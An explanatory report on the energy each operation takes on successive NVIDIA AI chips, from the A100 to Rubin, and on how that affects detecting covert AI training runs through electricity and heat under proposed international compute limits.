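# Energy per training operation across AI chip generations and the power signature of covert training

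## What a covert training run is and why its electricity matters

In a covert training run, an operator trains an AI model beyond a limit that states have agreed on and hides it from the other parties. No international agreement sets such a limit today. Several groups of researchers have proposed one, but their proposals only work if the parties can check on each other. Among other things, the parties could check electricity use, because training a large model takes a great deal of electricity for weeks or months, nearly all of which ends up as heat. But each new generation of AI chips does the same arithmetic with less energy, so a run of a given size now needs less electricity than it did a few years ago and may be easier to hide.

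### Measuring a training run

The models behind today's chatbots are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, the developer trains the model on text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model predicts the next token, and a program calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts all of them slightly. A large training run repeats this for trillions of tokens.

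Nearly all the work in training is multiplication and addition on big tables of numbers. Developers do it on AI accelerators, chips that perform many thousands of these operations at once. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors, and people still call them GPUs. The largest runs use thousands of accelerators or more working together.

The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats total FLOP as a rough proxy for what a trained model might be able to do, and FLOP/s as a measure of what a group of chips could train. Dividing a run's total FLOP by the chips' FLOP/s gives the time the run takes.

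A common rule of thumb estimates the work in a run from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the chips use each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, and tracing the error back through the model takes about four more operations. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure of 3 × 10²⁴. The rule is of little use against a covert run because the operator will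 not publish the parameter or token count, so an outsider has to work from physical evidence.

Operations also differ in precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each value. The 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 were long the standard for training; FP8 uses 8 bits and FP4 uses 4. With fewer bits, a chip does more operations per second and spends less energy on each, but rounds more coarsely. Any limit in FLOP therefore needs a rule for counting operations in different formats. Scher and colleagues would use either the run's FP16 equivalent or the number of operations in the format actually used, whichever is higher. Under that rule, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower a run's count, even though the run uses less electricity.

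Chips also differ in speed, so the literature measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chip at 16-bit precision. A newer chip counts as more than one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts a server with eight of NVIDIA's later B200 chips at about 18 H100-equivalents.

### The limits that researchers have proposed

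*Taking control* (2023), a set of policy recommendations, called for capping training runs worldwide at 10²⁴ FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". The most complete draft agreement since then is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can show how to build it safely. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.

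The draft would also require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the total for 16 H100s), to be in a declared site open to inspection. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, were connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private people would exceed these limits by accident.

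The hardware rule is meant to protect the training limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that an undeclared cluster of permitted size, with 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

Other authors would set the ceiling higher. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system of chip controls and licensing to stop runs above a threshold. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a hard cap of 10²⁷ FLOP that counts computation for both training and running a model. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) gives the same ceiling, according to a comparison of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

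| Proposal | Prohibited above | Approval, licence or report above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Declared sites only above 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | none given | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as an example |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents), licensed above 10¹⁷ |
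| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited above 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100-equivalents), reported above 10¹⁸ |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than the others. They mention 10²⁵ as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite as an initial ceiling, which would trigger closer scrutiny, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit.

These are all proposals, and no treaty of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed treaty does not yet exist. The nearest thing to a precedent is a 2023 US executive order that required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). The requirement was temporary and did not ban such models.

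The strictest and loosest ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, and so does the electricity needed to just exceed each one on the same chips. No improvement in chips since 2020 comes near that factor, so where negotiators set the ceiling would matter more to an inspector than which chips a violator had bought. The ceiling would probably also change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year, which is a factor of 27 over three years. They would restrict research into algorithms partly for this reason, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the ceiling regularly. If the ceiling fell, inspectors would have to look for smaller violations, regardless of changes in hardware.

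A violator could run forbidden training in a data centre that inspectors already know about, or in an undeclared data centre or on a scattered collection of undeclared chips (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). In the first case, inspectors know where the building is and may have a meter on its power supply, but they need to work out what the chips are doing. In the second, they have to find the data centre or the chips.

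### Energy, power and heat

Energy is measured in joules. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate of using energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Electricity companies bill for energy in watt-hours. A watt-hour is one watt used for one hour, or 3,600 joules, and a kilowatt-hour is a thousand watt-hours. For large sites, it is easier to use megawatts (millions of watts) and gigawatt-hours (billions of watt-hours). According to Parshall, an average American household draws about 1.2 kilowatts, which adds up to about 10,500 kilowatt-hours over a year.

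A hidden run can draw less power by taking longer, even if it uses the same total energy. A site that draws 10 megawatts for 100 days uses 24 gigawatt-hours, as does a site that draws 5 megawatts for 200 days. The two runs could do the same training and produce the same model, but the second puts half the load on the local grid and gives off heat at half the rate. Someone watching for large loads might therefore notice only the first, although annual consumption would be the same for both.

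A single operation uses so little energy that it is usually measured in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. Current chips use on the order of one picojoule per operation or less.

Almost all of this energy becomes heat. The current warms the chips and wiring, the air moved by the fans soon slows and its motion turns to heat, and the light that leaves through fibre-optic cables carries off a negligible amount. A site that draws 10 megawatts must therefore remove about 10 megawatts of heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten use that one figure for both the electrical load and the heat load of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Better chips that halve the site's electricity use would also halve its heat.

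Measurements of a site's electrical load and its heat output therefore measure the same quantity. Having both is still useful because they come from different instruments. A site with its own generator may not appear in a utility's records, but it must still release its own heat and the generator's.

### Electricity as evidence

Researchers on verification turn to electricity for a physical reason first. In the words of Kimpson and colleagues, "every operation costs energy and total energy therefore budgets total work". They write the power of a machine as a simple sum:

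power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead covers idle chips, cooling and everything else that is not arithmetic. A meter measures only the total on the left, so an inspector who wants the number of operations also has to know the other terms, which vary. The energy per operation changes with the number format, the voltage, the values being multiplied and the distance the data must travel inside the chip. For one older manufacturing process, published estimates for arithmetic and on-chip memory access range from 0.03 to 100 picojoules. The same reading could come from many low-energy operations or a few high-energy ones, and the operator controls all the settings that determine which. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly. More efficient chips make the problem harder because they can perform more operations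 with the same power.

The second attraction is that outsiders can observe electricity use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without the consent of the state it suspects. The monitoring state might obtain grid data through espionage, or measure grid activity with its own devices, and then estimate the number of operations from the energy reaching a site. They point to economists who have checked the plausibility of China's reported growth against its electricity use. They also consider infrared images promising, because the heat of a large computing site is hard to mask. They caution that coarse readings may catch only large violations.

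Baker and colleagues would instead install power meters inside declared data centres, next to the chips, to check that the computation an operator declares is roughly consistent with the power used. For the agreement as a whole, they would track computation rather than electricity, because electricity has so many other uses that tracking all of it would intrude on far more people. They would use satellite images only as a supplement. They disagree with Wasil and colleagues less than it seems, because they mostly want to check what happens in known data centres, while Wasil and colleagues also want to find unknown ones. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include power monitoring as a way to find hidden sites.

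The remaining argument for measuring electricity is that a meter clamped to the incoming cable doesn't require trust in hardware or people under the operator's control. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) observe in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that activity logs on the chips, devices that record network traffic and interviews with staff all require some such trust. The meter can also show how the load changes over time. In the usual kind of large run, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a lighter phase in which they exchange results, and the site's power rises and falls with them.

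A site's power signature is what an outside observer can learn from its electricity use: how large the load is, how steady it stays over days and weeks, and whether it rises and falls in a regular pattern. Its thermal signature consists of the heat it produces and the equipment that removes that heat. Four steps connect a chip's efficiency to the chance that someone notices either signature. Parshall's numbers for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP over two years can be used to illustrate them.

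1. **Energy per operation to total electricity.** Multiply the energy per operation by the number of operations. Parshall's estimate works out at about 2 picojoules per operation for everything the site uses, so 10²⁷ operations take about 560 gigawatt-hours.
2. **Total electricity to average power.** Divide by the length of the run. Over two years the average is 32 megawatts, the load of about 20,000 H100s with their cooling, or of 26,000 homes.
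3. **Average power to signature.** The site shows up as a 32-megawatt load that hardly varies between day and night, and as 32 megawatts of heat. At the 10²⁴ limit the same arithmetic gives 32 kilowatts, about as much as 27 homes.
4. **Signature to chance of detection.** This depends on what else nearby looks similar and on who is measuring. A steady 32 megawatts would be conspicuous in a suburb and much less so beside a metal smelter.

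A chip that needs half the energy per operation halves the figures in the first three steps if the operator does the same run in the same time. The operator may instead use the saving to finish in one year at the original 32 megawatts, or to train a model with twice the computation.

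## Energy per operation from the A100 to Rubin

Two numbers on a manufacturer's datasheet give a first estimate of the energy an AI chip needs for each operation. Rated power is the sustained power, in watts, that the chip can draw at full load. The peak rate is the number of operations it could do each second if its arithmetic units never had to wait for data. Dividing one by the other gives the peak energy per FLOP:

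peak energy per FLOP = rated power ÷ peak rate

NVIDIA's A100 chip, released in 2020, is rated at 400 watts and has a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which works out to 1.28 picojoules (pJ) per operation. A real training run uses more energy per operation because chips wait for data and the site also powers cooling and other equipment. The peak figure is still convenient for comparing chip generations because anyone can calculate it from published specifications.

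Comparing every chip at 16 bits isolates the gain from better hardware. Comparing an old chip's 16-bit rate with a new chip's 4-bit rate would also include the gain from using less precise numbers.

Sparsity can also distort the comparison. NVIDIA often quotes a doubled rate that applies only when two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, so that the chip can skip them. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that developers ignored this feature on earlier chips because it meant pruning and retraining a model. The dense rate, without the doubling, is therefore the one that matters for training. NVIDIA's datasheet for its Blackwell chips lists 16-bit rates with sparsity, while the datasheet for their successor, Rubin, lists them without it. Comparing the listed rates directly makes Rubin look slower than the fastest Blackwell chip of 2024, when it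 is actually 1.6 times as fast.

### From 1.28 to about 0.45 picojoules

NVIDIA sells its Blackwell chips in two main forms. The B200 goes into eight-chip servers. The GB200 combines two Blackwell chips with a general-purpose processor, and 36 of these units fill a liquid-cooled rack. The B300 and GB300 are the equivalents for Blackwell Ultra, a revised version of the chip.

The A100's ratings come from NVIDIA (2021), and the B200's and GB200's come from NVIDIA (2026). NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts and a sparse rate of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, and the dense rate is half that. The cloud company Verda lists ratings for the B300 and GB300, and NVIDIA gives Rubin's speed in a June 2026 datasheet. For the GB200 and GB300, the table shows figures for one of the two AI chips.

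| Chip | Launch year | Rated power (watts) | Dense 16-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak energy per FLOP (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 312 | 1.28 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 989 | 0.71 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 0.44 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1,200 | 2,500 | 0.48 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1,100 | 2,250 | 0.49 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 0.56 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800 to 2,300 | 4,000 | 0.45 to 0.58 |

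Efficiency at 16 bits nearly tripled from the A100 to the B200 but has not improved since. At these peak figures, the chips in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest ceiling that researchers have proposed, would use 356 megawatt-hours if they were A100s, 197 if they were H100s, 123 if they were B200s and between 125 and 160 if they were Rubins. A violator training in 16-bit arithmetic would therefore save no electricity by replacing B200s with Rubins, although the run would need fewer chips.

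Rubin's range is wide because its power rating is unsettled. NVIDIA's datasheet gives no power rating for the chip and mentions 1,800 watts only as an assumption behind some performance charts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* described a rise in the rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains the two numbers as settings of the same chip, with 1,800 watts giving the best performance per watt and 2,300 watts the highest speed. Moving to the higher setting raises a rack's power by 20% but its speed by much less.

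NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site fits the lower setting, 1,800 watts, better. NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin chips in the site, which allows 2,500 watts for each chip and its share of the other processors, the network and the cooling. If each chip drew 2,300 watts, only 200 would remain for the rest. NVIDIA still assumes that every chip reaches the full 4,000 trillion FLOP/s. A Rubin held to 1,800 watts may well be slower, in which case 0.45 pJ is too low.

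The measure has the same weakness for older chips. NVIDIA gives the same peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s for versions of the A100 rated at 250, 300 and 400 watts. On paper, the 250-watt version needs only 0.80 pJ per operation. The H100 NVL, a version of the H100 rated at 350 to 400 watts, needs 0.42 to 0.48 pJ, as good as a B200. These figures probably understate the energy that low-power versions use, because the peak rate assumes a fast clock, and a chip that reaches its power limit under heavy load has to slow down. The table avoids most of this problem by using the highest-power version of the A100 and H100, but even for these versions the rate and the power are both upper limits, and the chip may not reach them at the same time.

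### Where the energy goes

A chip represents a bit as a voltage on a wire, high for a 1 and low for a 0. The wire and the transistors attached to it hold a small electric charge, and their capacitance is the amount of charge they take per volt. To change a 0 into a 1, the power supply pushes charge onto the wire. To change it back, the chip drains the charge away. One full cycle turns this much energy into heat:

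switching energy = capacitance × voltage²

The energy of an operation is the sum of this quantity over all the wires and transistors that switch, plus a little leakage. Engineers can reduce it by lowering the voltage or the capacitance, or by arranging the work so that fewer wires and transistors switch.

Lowering the voltage is especially effective because energy scales with the square of the voltage, so a 10% cut saves 19% of the energy. But transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a faster clock needs a higher one. This is probably the main reason the GB200's chips, which share the B200's design, draw 20% more power for 11% more speed.

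Smaller transistors have less capacitance, and the power each one dissipates falls with the square of its linear dimensions, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). (CMOS is the standard technology for making chips.) The capacitance of wires, however, has barely changed in one to two decades. It is about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 finding that wires caused about half of the switching losses, and they think it likely that wires now cause most of them.

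A short calculation shows how much this matters. At 0.65 volts, a typical supply voltage, charging and discharging one millimetre of wire takes about 0.08 pJ. Moving a 16-bit number that far takes 16 wires. If all of them switch, the move costs about 1.35 pJ, which is more than the A100's entire peak energy for one operation. Longer trips cost more still, as some rough figures that Ho and colleagues collected show:

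| Step | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 0.6 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1 to 10 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 |

On these figures, arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of the H100's 0.71 pJ per operation. Reading one 16-bit number from memory takes 80 pJ, the same energy as the arithmetic for 500 operations, so to be efficient a chip has to use each number it fetches many times.

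Matrix units make this reuse possible. For each operation, an ordinary processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and reads two numbers, and these steps use most of the energy. NVIDIA's matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, multiply two small tables of numbers with a single instruction. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations but only 2n² input numbers, or n operations for each number fetched. Going from 16 rows and columns to 128 therefore raises the operations per number from 16 to 128, which spreads the energy used for fetching and control over more arithmetic.

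Each generation has taken this further. The number of threads (parallel strands of a program) that work together on one matrix instruction rose from 32 in the A100 to 128 in the H100. In Blackwell, two neighbouring processing blocks can share the numbers for one multiplication, and each block has 256 kilobytes of extra memory beside its tensor cores for intermediate results, according to an NVIDIA article on Blackwell Ultra.

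Much overhead still remains. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it does per clock tick and got about 148,000 transistors per operation. They assume that at least a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves roughly 50,000. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. The rest of the 50,000, about nine-tenths, handle control, data movement and the chip's other functions.

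### Why the gains stopped at 16 bits

The H100 did 3.2 times as many operations per second as the A100 for 1.75 times the power. According to NVIDIA, its tensor cores did twice the work per processing block, and it had more blocks and a faster clock. NVIDIA also moved to a newer manufacturing process with smaller transistors.

Blackwell could not gain much from smaller transistors because NVIDIA used a manufacturing process similar to the H100's. NVIDIA instead joined two large pieces of silicon into one chip with 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as in the H100. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 and uses 1.4 times the power. Most of the energy saving per operation must therefore have come from design, such as the shared inputs and nearby memory, and from the choice of voltage and clock speed.

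Neither of the next two steps reduced the energy per 16-bit operation. Blackwell Ultra has the same number of transistors and the same 16-bit rate as Blackwell, but the rack version's rated power rose from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. In return, it does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast, has 1.5 times as much memory, and doubles the speed of some calculations that language models need.

Rubin uses a new manufacturing process and has 336 billion transistors. Chu and colleagues break its speed-up over the GB200 into three factors. The number of processing blocks rose from 160 to 224, a factor of 1.4, and the clock speed rose from 1.90 to 2.38 gigahertz, a factor of 1.25. NVIDIA also doubled the width of the tensor cores, but only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Multiplied together, these factors give the 3.5-fold speed-up in those formats. At 16 bits, only the first two factors apply. They would give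 a 1.75-fold speed-up, but the published rates give 1.6.

Power rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 over the same step, which cancels the gain. Part of the increase probably comes from the faster clock. Rubin draws an average of 5.4 to 6.8 nanowatts per transistor, about the same as the GB200's 5.8, even though Rubin's transistors are smaller.

Memory probably accounts for another part of the extra power. Rubin can read 22 terabytes per second from its memory, against 8 for the GB200 and 3.35 for the H100. At Ho and colleagues' 5 pJ per bit, memory running at full speed would draw 880 watts in Rubin, 320 in the GB200 and 134 in the H100. Newer memory may need less energy per bit, so the figure for Rubin is more likely too high than too low. Still, a good share of the extra power goes into moving data faster, and the peak energy per FLOP is calculated as if it all went into arithmetic. A training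 job that is often limited by memory bandwidth would gain more from Rubin than the table suggests.

Chu and colleagues interpret the design as a sign that NVIDIA expects most training, and most use of trained models, to move to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. A similar shift away from 32-bit arithmetic has already happened. Dividing rated power by the ordinary 32-bit rate gives 10.4 pJ per operation for the H100 and 13.3 pJ for the B200, so the newer chip is less efficient on paper. Chip designers have limited area and power to allocate, so a format that few customers use for heavy work stops improving.

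### Published trends

Several estimates of long-run progress are in circulation, and they differ by more than a factor of two in annual growth.

| Estimate | What it covers | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law, early period | Computers, 1946 to 2000 | 1.5 years | 59% |
| Koomey's law, later period | Computers after 2000 | 2.7 years | 29% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI chips from 2010 to 2023, 32-bit | 3.0 years | 26% |
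| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading AI chips | 2 years | 40% |

Koomey's law describes how fast computers have improved in operations per joule. Ho and colleagues quote its early and later rates. The early rate amounts to 1.6 times a year, and no recent estimate for AI chips in a fixed format is close to that.

The other two estimates, both from the research group Epoch AI, measure different things. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) tracked 43 AI chips in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out the large gains from tensor cores and shorter numbers. On the average chip, 16-bit arithmetic in tensor cores ran about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and on the H100 it ran about 15 times as fast. The estimate therefore describes steady improvement in a format that designers were gradually giving less priority.

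Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) looked only at the leading chips, including Google's TPUs. A trend through the best chip of each period can reflect a new kind of hardware as soon as it appears, which probably explains much of the difference. At the time, the most efficient chips at 16 bits were Meta's MTIA, which works out at 0.48 pJ per operation, and the H100, so Google's TPUs ranked no higher than third. Epoch AI thought Blackwell might be even more efficient, depending on its power consumption, but it turned out to be about as efficient as the MTIA.

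At 16 bits, NVIDIA's chips improved by about 30% a year from the A100 to the B200, which is between Epoch AI's two figures. Extending the comparison to Rubin lowers the average to between 14% and 19%. If chips had improved by 40% a year since the A100, a 2026 chip would need only 0.17 pJ per operation, about a third of what Rubin needs. Anyone who uses the 40% trend to project the electricity use of a future covert run is therefore assuming that the operator will also move to number formats with fewer bits.

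NVIDIA advertises far larger gains than any of these. It projects that a GB200 rack will do 25 times as much as H100s at the same power, and that Rubin will produce up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. Both claims concern answering users' requests with a trained model, and they combine the effects of number format, memory, networking and software. Ibarra and colleagues checked the second claim against early test results from the cloud company CoreWeave. The tenfold gain appeared only at one response speed and against a GB200 running software from 2025. Against a GB300 with July 2026 software, Rubin produced about twice as much per megawatt at ordinary response speeds and about four times as much at faster ones. These gains are a poor guide to the energy needed to train a model, because chips spend more of their time on arithmetic during training and less on waiting for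 memory.

### How far efficiency could still rise

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A practical switch needs ten to a hundred times more, or random heat would flip it too often. Ho and colleagues started from this minimum to estimate an upper limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary chips. They used 4-bit numbers because that format needs the least energy.

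They estimated the transistors' energy use per operation by multiplying the energy each switch would dissipate, at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, by the number of switches per operation, 30 to 3,000. The number of switches depends on how much control circuitry the designers could remove. The product implies a ceiling between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. They then added the energy lost in wires and through leakage. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or about 0.0002 pJ per operation, which they describe as roughly 200 times better than the processors of 2023.

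That multiple depends on how one converts the efficiency of 2023 chips to 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 cannot do directly. It is consistent with multiplying the H100's 16-bit efficiency by 16, which assumes that energy per operation falls with the square of the number of bits. Real chips have gained less than that from using fewer bits. Rubin's dense 4-bit rate works out to 0.05 to 0.07 pJ per operation, so the central estimate is still 240 to 310 times better than Rubin, which came out three years after the paper.

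The uncertainty is much larger than these differences. At the pessimistic end of the range for transistors, the limit would be only about 17 times better than Rubin, even before counting the wires. If the central estimate is right, efficiency could double about eight more times, which would take about 16 years at Epoch AI's faster rate and 24 at its slower one. The estimate covers only chips that lose the energy stored in each wire when they discharge it. Reversible designs would recover some of that energy and could in principle go beyond the limit, but they would require a substantial hardware redesign.

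## What lower-precision arithmetic saves

NVIDIA's chips have not become more efficient at 16-bit arithmetic since 2024, and almost all further savings have come from using shorter numbers. Based on datasheet figures, the Rubin chip needs nearly nine times as much energy for a 16-bit operation as for a 4-bit one. Real training runs have saved far less, partly because some steps still need longer numbers.

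### Why shorter numbers need less energy

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several set the number's scale (the exponent), and the rest hold its digits. FP16 has 10 bits for digits, BF16 has 7, the more precise of the two common FP8 formats has 3, and FP4 has 1. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

To multiply two such numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their digits. As in long multiplication on paper, it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. FP16 has 11 digits, counting a leading 1 that the formats leave out to save space, so it needs 11 × 11 = 121 one-bit products. FP8 needs 4 × 4 = 16, and FP4 needs 2 × 2 = 4.

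Other parts of the operation shrink less. Blackwell chips add the products in higher precision and produce a 32-bit result even when the inputs have 4 bits, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length in bits. On the figures that *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes for an H100, fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes 187 picojoules (pJ), and a 4-bit number takes 47 pJ. Shorter numbers also take less space. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025) puts the parameters of GPT-3, a 2020 model, at 350 gigabytes in 16-bit form and about 90 gigabytes in 4-bit form.

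### Measurements on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the number format affects the energy an A100 chip uses per operation. They had the chip repeatedly multiply 2,048-by-2,048 matrices for about 1.5 seconds at a time, then divided the energy reading from its built-in counter by the number of operations. They tested 60 combinations of five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of data. The data came either mostly from on-chip memory or from main memory, and ranged from all zeros to patterns that flip as many bits as possible.

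| What they varied | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integer | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.88 |
| Data location | 1.04 |

Each ratio is a median over tests in which the other two factors stayed the same. In FP16, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, depending mainly on the data. The 1.28 pJ from the A100's datasheet is near the bottom of that range.

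The 13.5-fold spread overstates what shorter numbers save by themselves. The A100's tensor cores do not support full 32-bit numbers, so the 32-bit tests probably ran on the chip's ordinary cores, which are much less efficient. FP16 and BF16 used about the same energy, although multiplying BF16's digits takes only about half as many one-bit products as multiplying FP16's. Either the A100 uses the same circuits for both, or the multipliers account for only a small share of the energy.

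Going from 16 to 8 bits saved much less. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues increased the number of multiplications in a fixed ten-second window and measured the extra energy. Each extra operation took 0.77 pJ in FP16 and 0.53 pJ with 8-bit integers, a saving of 31%. The datasheet implies a 50% saving because the A100's peak rate is twice as high at 8 bits, but their 8-bit program ran only 1.25 times as fast as the FP16 one.

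Those multiplications used zeros, which take the least energy to multiply. The team also ran one layer of a real language model on real text, with its main multiplications in 8-bit integers. The energy rose to between 2.5 and 3.2 pJ per operation, five to six times as much. Real data flips more bits than zeros do, and the layer also had to rescale numbers and do some operations in FP16.

### Peak energy at 8 and 4 bits

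Chipmakers introduced hardware for 16-bit training in 2016, for FP8 in 2022 and for FP4 in 2025, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025). Halving the number of bits in each value has often doubled the speed, because the same wires can deliver twice as many values to the arithmetic units.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that the GB200 runs at twice its 16-bit rate at 8 bits and four times that rate at 4 bits, while the GB300 runs at six times its 16-bit rate at 4 bits. The table below uses the same multiples for the B200 and B300. The H100 also doubles its rate at 8 bits. All rates are dense. The Rubin rates come from NVIDIA's datasheet.

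| Chip | Dense 8-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Dense 4-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak pJ at 16 bits | Peak pJ at 8 bits | Peak pJ at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 (integers only) | none | 1.28 | 0.64 | none |
| H100 | 1,979 | none | 0.71 | 0.35 | none |
| B200 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| GB200 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
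| GB300 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 35,000 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.07 |

Most of Rubin's gain over Blackwell is in the short formats. It needs about the same energy for a 16-bit operation as the GB200, but only about half as much for an 8-bit or 4-bit one. (The datasheet also lists 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for running models in 4-bit arithmetic, but that is a sparse rate.)

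NVIDIA's projection for training is consistent with this. The company expects that training a model with ten trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200 chips. Since each Rubin draws 1.5 to 1.9 times as much power, the Rubins would use 38% to 48% as much energy in total as the GB200s.

At these peak figures, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 356 megawatt-hours of chip energy on A100s in 16-bit arithmetic, 98 on H100s in FP8, 31 on B200s in FP4 and 14 to 18 on Rubins in FP4. Of the 20- to 25-fold reduction from A100 to Rubin, better hardware at a constant 16 bits accounts for a factor of 2 to 3, and the switch from 16-bit arithmetic to FP4 accounts for a factor of nearly 9.

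However, chips tend to fall short of their peak 4-bit rates. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) found that large 4-bit multiplications on a B300 ran at only about half the peak rate, even with NVIDIA's software library. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) tested the tensor cores on a B200 and measured 7,700 trillion FLOP/s, much closer to the peak. It identified memory speed and the overhead of launching programs as the real bottlenecks.

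### How much training runs have saved

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) compared BF16 and FP8 in actual training. Training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 128 H100s with NVIDIA's December 2024 software took 3.63 joules per token in BF16 and 2.46 in FP8, a saving of about a third, compared with the half that the datasheet implies.

The energy figures are based on an estimate of the cluster's power rather than a metered value. Energy per token fell by almost exactly the same proportion as training time, so the estimate probably assumed similar power in both formats. The figures therefore mainly measure speed, and a meter might show a somewhat different saving.

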